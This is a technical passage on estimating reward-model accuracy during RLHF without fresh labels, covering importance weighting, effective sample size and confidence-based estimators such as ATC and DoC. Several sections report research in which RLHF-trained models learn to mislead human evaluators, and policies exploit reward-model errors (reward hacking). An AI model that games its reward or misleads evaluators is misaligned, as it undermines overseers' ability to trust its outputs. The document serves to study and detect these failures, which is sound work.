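The covariate shift assumption fails if people would now label the same pair differently, which can happen when their instructions change. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare routes that a vehicle took through a simple game. Training people to judge by a particular criterion changed their preferences, although the game's rewards stayed the same. Rewording the question alone had a significant effect only for some criteria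 and settings. The size of these effects may not carry over to text, since people were comparing sequences of moves.

New annotators can also change the labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. In the paper's data, removing the ratings of highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Opinions differ more about harm than about, say, arithmetic. Still, a developer who changes annotators between the old labels and a later check may record a loss of accuracy that the policy did not cause.

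When developers take their source data from a public dataset, several things change at once. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models across preference datasets and found that prompts, response styles and labeling rules all varied together, so its comparisons can't show which of these caused the loss of accuracy. Reweighting outputs could correct for the change in style but not for the difference in labeling rules.

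Whether covariate shift holds for outputs that mislead people depends on what the label means. If it means what an annotator would say, covariate shift still holds, because a persuasive wrong answer would have fooled the same annotator before training. It fails if the label means which output is better. The old labels may have matched true quality well because the initial policy rarely wrote persuasive wrong answers, and training can make such answers common. Even a perfect estimate of the reward model's agreement with annotators would then be too high as an estimate of its accuracy.

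How often this happens is uncertain. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that after RLHF, people working under time limits approved wrong answers more often, by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming tasks. But in the blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

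*Machine Bullshit* (2025) is consistent with the original study. It found that RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a benchmark of marketplace conversations, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

### Training selects for the reward model's errors

Label-free estimators are known for working well on a different kind of shift from the one a policy's new outputs create. Garg and colleagues' tests included blurred and noisy photographs, sketches of familiar objects, satellite images and product reviews. These inputs differ from the training data for reasons unrelated to the classifier's mistakes.

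Reinforcement learning against a reward model resembles protein design, where an engineer trains a model to predict some property of a protein, such as how brightly it glows, then searches for new proteins with high predictions. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls the result feedback covariate shift. The trained model influences which proteins are tested, but each protein's true label stays the same. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the idea to repeated rounds, which resembles RLHF when developers keep retraining the reward model.

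The feedback makes new inputs depend on the data that trained the model, which breaks the usual statistical guarantees. A developer can avoid most of this problem by estimating accuracy on labeled pairs that weren't used to train or choose the reward model. The feedback also leads the search to favor inputs that the model overrates, as policy drift does, and using separate labeled pairs doesn't prevent this. In a protein design experiment, *Beyond the training set* (2023) found that the model's error grew greatly as the search went on.

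*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how quickly this can happen in RLHF. For one prompt, the initial policy writes a good output (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a fair one (0.6) 49% of the time and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward is 0.6 times quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score unrelated to quality. If the spurious score is, say, 0 for the good and fair outputs and 1 for the bad one, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The reward model correctly ranks the good output above the fair one but puts the bad one first.

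The table applies the exact solution of the penalized objective, with penalty strength β. Pair accuracy covers pairs of two different outputs.

| Policy | Share of bad outputs | Average reward | Average quality | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 | 92% |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 | 56% |
| β = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 | 8% |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0% |

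Pair accuracy falls sharply while average quality is still higher than at the start, because the policy stops producing the fair output and the easy comparisons all involved that output. The reward model's scores for the three outputs never change. Here a large labeled dataset would include the bad output, so reweighting could in principle predict the fall. If the initial policy wrote the bad output only twice in a million outputs, the labeled data would probably not include it, but a weak enough penalty would still make it the policy's most common output.

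Most estimators also use the score that training increases. On natural shifts, low confidence is a useful warning sign because classifiers tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Garg and colleagues' estimator, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), relies on this tendency. Optimization, however, pushes a policy toward unfamiliar outputs that score well, and when one is compared with an ordinary output, the reward model can prefer the wrong one by a large margin. Reweighting also depends on the score, though indirectly. In the exact solution, an old output's weight is proportional to e^(r/β), so the estimate depends most on the outputs that the reward model rates highest. This is the right emphasis, but it makes the effective sample size small because a few old pairs carry most of the weight.

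Adding reward models doesn't remove the need for an assumption. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that developers can't use the scores and disagreement within a group of judges to identify an error that all the judges share, unless they have outside evidence or make further assumptions. Developers can partly check some of the assumptions in the table below without labels.

| Family | Assumption in place of labels | How training can break it | What unlabeled outputs can check |
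|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | People would label any given pair as before, and the old data include enough pairs of every kind that the policy now writes | The policy takes up habits that were rare or absent in the old outputs | Overlap, in part, from each output's probability under the old and new policies; not whether labeling has changed |
| Confidence | After correction on old pairs, a margin of a given size means the same accuracy on new pairs | The policy finds outputs that win large margins without being better | Whether margins have changed, but not what they now mean |
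| Comparison between reward models | The models make different mistakes, so they disagree more when they are wrong more often | The policy finds a mistake that all the models share | How much the models disagree, but not how often they are wrong together |
| Flagging unfamiliar outputs | Wrongly scored outputs look unlike the source data, or their scores change under small edits that should not matter | The policy finds overrated outputs that look ordinary and keep their scores under such edits | How many outputs look unusual or have unstable scores, but not how many of those the reward model gets wrong |

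## Reweighting old labels to match the new policy

Importance weighting reuses old labels by counting each labeled pair in proportion to how likely the current policy is to produce it, relative to the initial policy. A pair that has become three times as likely counts three times. Pollsters do something similar when too few young people answer a survey, giving each young respondent more weight.

Write p₀ for an output's probability under the initial policy and pₜ for its probability at step t, both for a given prompt. A pair of outputs a and b gets the weight

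w = (pₜ(a) / p₀(a)) × (pₜ(b) / p₀(b)),

and the estimated pair accuracy is

(total weight of the correctly ranked pairs) / (total weight of all pairs).

In most uses of importance weighting, statisticians have to estimate these ratios. A language model assigns a probability to every token, so a developer can calculate the ratio for each old output by running it through both policies, multiplying the token probabilities under each, and dividing the new policy's result by the old policy's.

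The earlier example with a good, a fair and a bad output shows the method working. With β = 0.1, training makes the good output 1.60 times as likely as before, the fair one 0.26 times and the bad one 4.35 times. Suppose people have labeled 10,000 pairs of different outputs from the initial policy:

| Pair | Number of pairs | Reward model's ranking | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
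| Good and fair | 9,246 | Right | 0.423 | 3,908 |
| Good and bad | 377 | Wrong | 6.95 | 2,620 |
| Fair and bad | 377 | Wrong | 1.15 | 433 |

The reward model ranks 92% of the old pairs correctly. The weighted estimate is 3,908 / 6,961, or 56%, which matches the model's true accuracy on the new policy's pairs.

The method works because a pair turns up in the old data with probability p₀(a) × p₀(b), and multiplying by the weight gives pₜ(a) × pₜ(b), its probability under the current policy. If the old data include every pair drawn, even pairs of identical outputs, the weights average 1 in the long run. The developer could then divide the total weight of the pairs the reward model gets right by the number of pairs, and the estimate would be right on average. The example leaves out identical pairs, so its weights average only about 0.70, and the developer has to divide by the total weight of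 all pairs instead. This adds a small bias in small samples but keeps the estimate between 0 and 1.

Reweighting requires overlap between the two policies' outputs and unchanged preferences. The new prompts must also come from the same distribution as the old ones, or the weight needs another factor to correct for the difference. The developer must also know the probability of each old output under the policy that generated it, which depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the outputs are. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama sampled the labeled outputs at temperature 1.0 and the training outputs at 0.7, so the two distributions differed even before training. These probabilities are often unavailable for public datasets with outputs from many models.

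### Effective sample size

An estimate can be right on average and still be useless if a few pairs carry most of the weight. The effective sample size expresses this as a number of equally weighted pairs:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size equals the number of pairs when all weights are equal and falls to nearly 1 when one pair has nearly all the weight. *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide for gravitational-wave researchers, traces the formula to Kish's 1965 work on how unequal weights reduce precision. In the three-output example, the 10,000 pairs have an effective sample size of about 2,400.

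For real outputs, the loss depends on how far the policy has moved. Suppose that among the initial policy's outputs, the logarithm of pₜ/p₀ roughly follows a Gaussian distribution with variance V. The ratio must average 1 over these outputs because the current policy's probabilities add up to 1, so the logarithm has mean −V/2. Among the current policy's outputs, the logarithm has the same variance but a mean of +V/2. That mean is by definition the KL divergence D, so V = 2D.

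The average squared ratio for one output is then e^V = e^(2D). A pair consists of two independent outputs, so its average squared weight is e^(4D), and the effective share of the labeled pairs is

e^(−4D).

| KL divergence per output, in nats (natural-log units) | Effective size of 10,000 labeled pairs |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6,700 |
| 0.5 | 1,350 |
| 1 | 180 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 10 | None (4 × 10⁻¹⁴) |

With 180 effective pairs, a developer can estimate an accuracy near 75% to within about six percentage points. At 2 nats, the estimate is worthless. Even 10 nats is an average of only 0.05 per token over a 200-token output, and Ackermann and colleagues plot some of their training runs on a scale that extends to 80 nats. Long outputs make the estimate worse because the variance of the full ratio can grow exponentially with length, as *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026)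 explains.

The formula is a rule of thumb. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, argue that deriving it takes so many approximations that the result is hard to defend even as a reasonable estimate. The formula also ignores what the developer is averaging, which *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) warns can cause substantial error.

It may also be too pessimistic. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the number of samples needed is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence, which for a pair of outputs is e^(2D) rather than e^(4D). *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the two results differ because squared weights are sensitive to a few huge values, while KL divergence dampens those values by averaging logarithms.

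By this measure, 10,000 labeled pairs could be enough up to about 4.6 nats. But the theorem gives the required number only up to a factor that depends on how much the log-weights vary. At 4.6 nats, one standard deviation of the log-weight corresponds to a factor of about 70 in the number of labels. Allowing for one standard deviation lowers the limit for 10,000 pairs to about 3 nats. At 10 nats, even without this allowance, the formula requires about 485 million labeled pairs.

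### When the weights look better than they are

The effective sample size and the variance computed from the sampled weights can both look fine even when the estimate is badly wrong, because the pairs with the largest weights are rare in the old data and may be missing from the sample.

Chatterjee and Diaconis show this for the variance with sequences of 100 coin tosses. They reweighted sequences from a fair coin to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and estimated a quantity whose true value was 1. With up to a million sequences, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small, so the estimate looked settled when it wasn't.

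They propose checking the largest weight's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated samples. If it is below, say, 1%, the sample is probably large enough. They also show that this check can fail. Suppose the old policy writes N outputs equally often, while the new policy writes one of them about half the time and the rest equally often. A sample much smaller than N will probably miss that one output. All the sampled weights are then equal, so the check passes even though the sample has no information about half of what the new policy writes. The check can fail in much the same way when a policy has adopted one rare exploit.

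Exact probabilities help somewhat, because the weights should average 1. In this example the sampled weights average only about 0.5, which shows that the sample misses about half of the new policy's probability. When outputs are long and the new policy is several nats from the old one, the sampled average will usually be far below 1, so the check mostly confirms that reweighting has failed.

### The chi-squared coverage bound

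Squared weights also determine the coverage coefficient in the error bound of Tang and colleagues. The coefficient is √(1 + χ²), and the bound is

average error on current outputs ≤ √(1 + χ²) × (root-mean-square error on the training distribution),

where the error is the reward model's score minus the true reward, and the left side is its absolute value. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (w − 1)² over the training distribution, with w here the weight of a single output and its prompt. Since the weights average 1, 1 + χ² is simply the average squared weight.

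The bound follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The average error on current outputs equals the average, over old outputs, of weight times error, and the average of a product is at most the product of the two factors' root-mean-square values.

Under the Gaussian approximation and with unchanged prompts, √(1 + χ²) equals e^D. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the reward model's root-mean-square error on the old outputs is 0.1. The bound on its average error on the new outputs is 0.27 when D is 1 nat. When D is 2.3 nats, the bound reaches 1, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1 anyway.

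The bound concerns overstatement, but the same inequality applies to ranking errors. If the reward model misranks a quarter of the old pairs, its error rate on new pairs is at most e^(2D) × √0.25. This limit reaches 100% when D is only 0.35 nats.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can't compute the bound from preference pairs, because pairs can't be used to measure the error against the true reward. The bound is more useful as a guide to collecting labels. They split √(1 + χ²) into a factor for changed prompts and a factor for the changed policy. Labeling outputs on the training prompts reduces the first factor to 1, and labeling outputs from a more recent policy reduces the second.

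### Flattened and capped weights

Statisticians often make unequal weights more even by raising each one to a power η between 0 and 1. This makes the estimate steadier, but the estimate then applies to a policy between the initial and current ones. If training has reached the exact solution of the penalized objective, that intermediate policy is roughly the one that a stronger penalty, β/η, would have produced.

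Under the Gaussian approximation, flattening raises the effective share of labeled pairs to e^(−4Dη²), and the in-between policy lies η²D nats from the initial one. At D = 10, an effective share of one tenth requires η of about 0.24, which puts the in-between policy only 0.58 nats from the initial one. The estimate is then usable, but it describes a policy much closer to the initial policy than to the new one.

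Some reinforcement learning algorithms flatten the weights by raising each one to the power 1/n, where n is the number of tokens in the output. *VESPO* (2026) points out that a short output that has changed moderately and a long one that has changed drastically can receive the same weight. *ReSPO* (2026) adds that the implied distribution stays closer to the old policy for longer outputs. An accuracy estimate that used these weights would therefore correct short answers more than long ones, which is a poor choice if the policy has learned to write longer answers.

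Relative weights put a ceiling on the correction by replacing w with

w / (α + (1 − α)w).

With α = 0.9, no weight can exceed 10, so a pair that should count 1,000 times counts only 9.9 times. These are the pairs that contain the policy's new behaviors, so if the reward model misranks them, the accuracy estimate is too high.

These biases matter less in training than in estimation. In one language model experiment, *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) found that dropping the weights gave more stable training and better final performance than using them in full or clipping them. When estimating accuracy, dropping the weights gives only the accuracy on the old outputs.

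### Weighting on kinds of output

A developer can also reweight by kind of output rather than exact wording. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) lets users write simple rules, called slicing functions, that mark whether an example has some property. The method compares how often combinations of these properties occur in the old and new data, then weights the old examples to match the new data. It can also correct for mistakes in the rules if the user knows roughly how often they occur.

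The earlier example of a trick that fools the reward model shows how much this can help. Suppose 2% of the initial policy's outputs use the trick and half of the current policy's do. Among 10,000 old pairs, about 392 contain exactly one output with the trick, and the reward model ranks only 10% of those correctly. It ranks 75% of the others correctly. Half of the new pairs contain exactly one such output, so the reweighted estimate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 75% = 42.5%, which matches the true accuracy. The effective sample size is about 1,500, no matter how many nats the policy has moved in other respects.

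But the developer has to know about the trick. Without a rule for it, the estimate stays at the old accuracy of 72.5%, which is 30 points too high. Chen and colleagues prove that the bias from missing properties is at most the change in those properties among examples that the rules treat as alike. The developer can't compute that change without knowing the missing properties.

In one experiment on face classification, the share of blurry photographs rose from 1% to 30%. Reweighting with blur as the only rule gave an accuracy estimate that was off by 0.16 percentage points on average. The unadjusted old accuracy was off by 1.74 points, and the best method that weighted on general image features was off by 0.53.

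In a harder test, classifiers had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the new sentences came from many more genres than the old ones. The rules used only each classifier's predictions and uncertainty. Across eight classifiers, the estimates were off by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 5.5 to 6.4 for the other methods. The largest error was 5.9 points, while each of the other methods had a largest error of at least 14.6.

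The third case is closest to a policy that has found an exploit. The new data consisted entirely of sentence pairs with heavily overlapping words, and the old data had almost no such pairs for one of the two answers. Chen and colleagues had to move 1% of the new data, with labels, into the old data before they could estimate anything. A single rule for overlapping words left an error of 16.9 points. Adding three more rules reduced it to 5.9, and adding another based on ordinary importance weighting reduced it to 0.6. They could measure these errors because they had labels for the new data. A developer without labels would see the estimate change with each added rule but wouldn't know when to stop adding them.

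Later methods replace handwritten rules with measures of similarity. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) computes weights over neighborhoods of similar sentences, and *OTROPE* (2026) corrects for the shift in a space where responses with similar meanings lie close together. Both avoid huge weights, but neither estimates reward model accuracy. Using them for that would be risky because a correct answer and a copy with one wrong number would probably be neighbors.

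### Retraining the reward model with reweighted labels

The fullest test of importance weighting in RLHF uses it to retrain the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues argue that, since the reward model can't match human preferences everywhere, training finds only the best fit for the initial policy's outputs. Once the policy changes, a different fit would be best, and more labels from the initial policy don't help because they only make the estimate of the old fit more precise. The reward model therefore becomes a statistically inconsistent estimate of the best fit for the current policy's outputs, and policy updates based on it are generally inconsistent too.

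Weighting each old pair's training loss by w removes this inconsistency in principle, but their bound on the remaining error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. If that weight is 10, matching the precision of unweighted training takes about 100 times as many labels.

They first illustrate the idea with a toy task in which the policy chooses points in a square and the true reward is a bumpy surface. The reward model is a neural network with only four hidden units, so it can fit the surface well in only one region at a time. As the policy moves, pair accuracy on its current choices falls quickly, and the true reward rises and then declines. Retraining with unflattened weights after every 200,000 samples restores accuracy near the current policy, and the policy gets close to the best possible reward in three rounds. In two dimensions, the old samples still cover the regions the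 policy moves to.

In the language model experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled about 278,000 pairs and judged the results. The main task was summarizing Reddit posts, scored by how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary. Across three random seeds, a 1-billion-parameter policy won 62.9% of comparisons after ordinary training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Retraining the reward model twice during the run raised this to 73.6%. Three larger policies also improved, by 9 to 28 points, but gains on a chatbot task were only about 3 to 4 points.

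The full method changes more than the reward model, though. At each retraining, it also resets PPO's value function, a network that predicts reward, and starts measuring the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the initial one. Ackermann and colleagues tested these changes separately on the summarization task, with one run each:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% |
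| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, one retraining | 68.6% |
| Full method, two retrainings | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference alone produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The remaining 4.2 points could be chance, since the standard deviation across seeds in the main experiment was 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the full method. The new reference lets the policy move further from its starting point, but weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO didn't match the full method. None of these variants retrains the reward model with equal weights, a comparison that would show whether the weighting itself helps.

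The weights were nearly equal because all the main language model experiments used a flattening power of 0.001, combined with relative weights. At that power, a pair that has become e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as likely gets a weight of 1.02. Ackermann and colleagues describe this as approximately averaging the probability ratio over tokens, but for their 106-token outputs, averaging would require a power of about 0.01. Powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% respectively, with no clear trend.

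These experiments therefore provide little evidence that reweighting can track accuracy in a language model run. Ackermann and colleagues were trying to improve the policy rather than estimate accuracy, and they report win rates and gold scores for their language models. A developer who used their flattened weights to estimate pair accuracy would get almost the same figure as the one measured before training.

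## Predicting accuracy from the reward model's confidence

Reweighting fails once the policy has moved a few nats, because too few of the old outputs resemble the new ones. Confidence methods use the new outputs directly. A developer samples pairs of outputs from the current policy, scores them with the reward model and measures the margin between the two scores in each pair. If the reward model is usually right when the margin is large and close to guessing when it is small, the developer can estimate its overall accuracy from the margins. The calculation doesn't use either policy's probabilities, so long outputs and large KL divergences don't make it harder. However, policy drift can still make the estimate too high or too low.

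### Three estimators

Write |m| for the size of a pair's margin and c = sigmoid(|m|) for the reward model's confidence. Average confidence takes c at face value:

estimated accuracy = mean c on new pairs.

The estimate is exact if the reward model is calibrated on the new pairs. Otherwise, its error is at most the expected calibration error on those pairs, because gaps between confidence and accuracy in different bins can cancel.

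Difference of confidences (DoC) corrects for miscalibration that already appears on the old labeled pairs:

estimated accuracy = accuracy on old pairs + (mean c on new pairs − mean c on old pairs).

If the reward model is ten points overconfident on both old and new pairs, the ten points cancel.

ATC, the estimator that Garg and colleagues proposed, counts pairs instead of averaging confidences. The developer first finds the threshold t for which the share of old pairs with |m| below t equals the error rate on the old pairs. Then

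estimated accuracy = share of new pairs with |m| of at least t.

(The formulas that Garg and colleagues print for average confidence and DoC mix up error and accuracy. The versions above give accuracy.)

An invented example shows how much the three can differ. The reward model produces only three sizes of margin, and its accuracy at each size is the same on old and new pairs.

| Margin | Confidence | Accuracy | Share of old pairs | Share of new pairs |
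|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 52% | 30% | 45% |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| 2.5 | 0.92 | 88% | 30% | 15% |

Accuracy is 70% on the old pairs and 64.6% on the new ones. Mean confidence falls from 73.5% to 67.8%, so the average-confidence estimate of new accuracy is 68% and the DoC estimate is 64%. The ATC threshold must have 30% of the old pairs below it, which puts it between 0.2 and 1.0. Only 55% of the new pairs are above it, so the ATC estimate is 55%, almost ten points too low.

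ATC counts every pair below the threshold as an error and every pair above it as correct, so its estimate is accurate when there are as many correctly ranked pairs below the threshold as wrongly ranked pairs above it. The threshold is chosen to make these two groups equal on the old pairs, where each is 15.6% of the total. On the new pairs they are 23.4% and 13.8%, so ATC underestimates accuracy by 9.6 percentage points. Counting all low-confidence predictions as errors does little harm in a problem with a thousand classes, where most of them are wrong, but it does more harm with two classes, where even a random guess is right half the time.

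A developer who assumes that accuracy at each margin is the same on the new pairs as on the old ones could drop the threshold, measure accuracy at each margin on the old pairs, and average those accuracies over the new pairs' margins. In the example this gives exactly 64.6%. This method is equivalent to reweighting the old pairs by margin. Garg and colleagues benchmarked a version with ten confidence bins, and ATC beat it on every dataset. This is probably because classifiers become less accurate at any given confidence under natural shifts, and ATC happens to offset this because it tends to underestimate accuracy when confidence drops.

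Average confidence can't fall below 50%, so it can't show that a reward model does worse than a coin toss, as some do. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested several reward models on the RM-Bench benchmark, whose hard pairs check whether superficial features such as style and length mislead the model. A well-known 27-billion-parameter model ranked 71.9% of the normal pairs correctly but only 42.1% of the hard ones. Its average confidence on the hard pairs would be at least 7.9 percentage points too high, whatever the margins were.

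### Variants that make no difference for pairs

Garg and colleagues tried ATC with confidence measured either by the probability of the predicted class or by the entropy of all the class probabilities. They tested each measure with and without temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant to improve calibration. In their multi-class tests, these choices often changed the estimation error by a point or more.

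For preference pairs, ATC gives the same result whether it uses confidence or entropy, and with or without temperature scaling. With two classes, entropy depends only on c and falls steadily as c rises, so both measures rank the pairs in the same order. Temperature scaling divides every margin by the same positive number, which also keeps the order. The same pairs therefore fall below the threshold in every case, so Garg and colleagues report a single ATC figure for the one two-class dataset in the benchmark.

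Temperature scaling does affect the other two estimators. Halving every margin in the example above would lower average confidence from 68% to 60% and raise DoC from 64% to 66%, while ATC would stay at 55%.

### The record on classifiers

Garg and colleagues' 2022 benchmark made ATC a standard baseline. They trained image and text classifiers, applied them to many shifted datasets, and compared each estimate with the true accuracy. The table gives the estimates' average error after temperature scaling, in percentage points, for some of the datasets.

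| Data | Shift | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Newly collected photographs and sketches | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet photographs | Blur, noise and other corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10 images | Blur, noise and other corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images | Later years and particular regions | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | New reviewers | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
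| CivilComments (toxic or not) | Comments that mention particular groups | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Living-17 animals | New subtypes of each class | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26 objects | New subtypes of each class | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

ATC had the smallest error of the three on all of these, and its estimates were within five points on most of the image shifts. The rows for CivilComments and new subtypes are the most relevant to reward models. CivilComments is text with two classes, and ATC's average error of seven points there is as large as many drops in accuracy that a developer would want to notice. New subtypes resemble the case where a policy starts to write kinds of output the reward model has never scored, and ATC's error was between 10 and 18 points on three of the four datasets with new subtypes.

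A correction fitted on labeled examples of one shift helped only partly with another. On Living-17, Garg and colleagues used shifted images of familiar subtypes to fit a line from DoC estimates to true accuracies. The line reduced DoC's error on new subtypes from 24.4 points to 13.3, still worse than ATC's uncorrected error of 10.2. A developer who tunes an estimator on labeled outputs from early checkpoints should likewise expect the tuning to help less when the policy later changes in a new way.

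### A shift that ATC handles exactly

Garg and colleagues prove that ATC is accurate for one simple kind of shift. Each input has two features, one that always indicates the right class and one that usually does, and a linear classifier relies on both. The shift changes only how often the second feature indicates the wrong class.

The same situation can arise with preference pairs. Suppose the quality difference between the two outputs in a pair is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 4 points. One output in each pair has headings, and the reward model adds one point for them. If the better output has the headings, the reward model always ranks the pair correctly, with a margin of at least 1. If the worse output has them, the reward model is wrong whenever the quality difference is below 1, which is the case for 25% of such pairs.

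If the worse output has the headings in 20% of the old pairs, the error rate is 5% and the ATC threshold is 0.5. Margins fall below 0.5 only when the worse output has the headings and the quality difference is between 0.5 and 1.5. This happens in 25% of the pairs where the worse output has the headings, which is also the error rate on those pairs. If the worse output has the headings in 80% of the new pairs, the error rate and the share of pairs below the threshold both rise to 20%, so ATC correctly estimates an accuracy of 80%.

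Garg and colleagues also show that ATC can overestimate accuracy if the reliable feature covers a narrower range in the new data. Suppose the new outputs never differ in quality by more than one point. The bonus then decides every comparison, so the reward model is wrong whenever the worse output has headings, which is 80% of pairs. But only half of those pairs have margins below 0.5, so ATC estimates 60% accuracy when the true accuracy is 20%. A policy whose outputs become more alike in quality moves toward this case.

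### Estimators since 2022

Newer methods have improved on ATC for images, often by using more than the confidence of single predictions. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve scores that need no labels from the new data. It measured how well a straight line fit the relationship between each score and a fixed model's true accuracy across many shifted datasets, with 1 for a perfect fit. ATC averaged 0.891 and DoC 0.865. The nuclear norm did best, at 0.984. It is the sum of the singular values of a table with one row of predicted probabilities for each input, and it is high when single predictions are confident and the predictions together cover all the classes. Measuring coverage helps because a classifier under shift often puts too many inputs into a few classes.

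Shuffling the preference pairs removes that extra signal. Because either output is equally likely to come first, the predictions always split evenly between the two classes, however badly the reward model does. If the developer enters each pair in both orders, the nuclear norm, scaled as Deng and colleagues scale it, becomes

1/2 + 1/2 × √(mean of (2c − 1)²).

This is just another average of the confidences. For example, if every pair has a confidence of 0.8, the result is 0.8, the same as average confidence.

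Having two classes doesn't alone cause this. Deng and colleagues also ranked 45 models on Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumors in tissue. The nuclear norm's ranking had a correlation of 0.772 with the true ranking, compared with 0.111 for ATC's. A tumor classifier can label far too many slides positive, and the uneven split then reveals the problem. But a reward model that scores each output separately can't produce an uneven split on shuffled pairs.

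Even where the nuclear norm works well, converting it into an accuracy estimate requires a fitted line. Fitting the line takes several labeled datasets with different shifts, which a developer doesn't have during a training run.

Another group of methods matches predictions to the class frequencies that the developer expects. Confidence optimal transport finds the smallest total change that turns the predicted probabilities into definite labels with those frequencies, and uses the size of that change as the estimated error. With shuffled pairs, the smallest change gives every pair its predicted class, so the method reduces to average confidence. Its thresholded version reduces to ATC and loses the advantage it has on images. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports average errors on a benchmark of ten image datasets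 of 12.3 points for average confidence, 12.7 for DoC, 8.5 for ATC and 6.7 for thresholded optimal transport.

Li and colleagues' own method, FRAP, had an average error of 6.5 points. It blends the classifier's predictions with those of CLIP, a general model trained on images and captions, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. It then scores each prediction by how well it matches the blend and applies a threshold as ATC does. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP with random predictions, the average error rose to 8.1 points, so most of the gain over ATC came from CLIP. Treating CLIP's labels as the truth gave an error of 10.3 points, so they were not good enough on their own. The idea carries over to reward models, where the second model could be another reward model or a stronger judge.

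The same benchmark is a reason to distrust any single ranking of estimators. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ATC was off by about 14 points, compared with 4 to 5 in the benchmark of Garg and colleagues. On handwritten digits, the order of the estimators reversed. Average confidence was off by 2 points and ATC by 10 to 14, whereas Garg and colleagues found errors of 15 points for average confidence and 2 to 4 for ATC after temperature scaling. Li and colleagues averaged over checkpoints from different stages of training and used a different network for the digits, which may explain part of the gap. An estimator's accuracy evidently depends on the classifier as well as on the shift, and neither benchmark included a reward model.

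Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, fit a separate correction for each class and combine several measures of confidence. They report that this reduces the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks. The two classes of a shuffled pair are interchangeable, so separate corrections for them would be identical. A developer could instead fit a separate threshold for each kind of output, such as code, essays and refusals. This would help when training changes how common each kind is, if the old labeled pairs include enough of each.

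### Reward models on shifted text

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) measures how a reward model's accuracy and calibration change under distribution shift. It tests a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on pairs of summaries that people had compared. The shift comes from machine-translating the original posts, the summaries or both from English into French, Spanish and German.

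The first two columns of figures below are their measurements, averaged over the three languages. If the reward model was overconfident at every margin size, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, and the DoC estimate follows from that.

| Translated text | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Implied mean confidence | DoC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% | 86.8% | 72.3% |
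| Posts | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81.1% | 66.6% |
| Summaries | 65.7% | 20.0% | 85.7% | 71.2% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84.2% | 69.7% |

Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, but the implied mean confidence fell by only about one point. DoC would therefore have missed most of the loss, and average confidence would have overestimated accuracy by 20 points. DoC would also have predicted the largest loss for translated posts, where accuracy barely changed.

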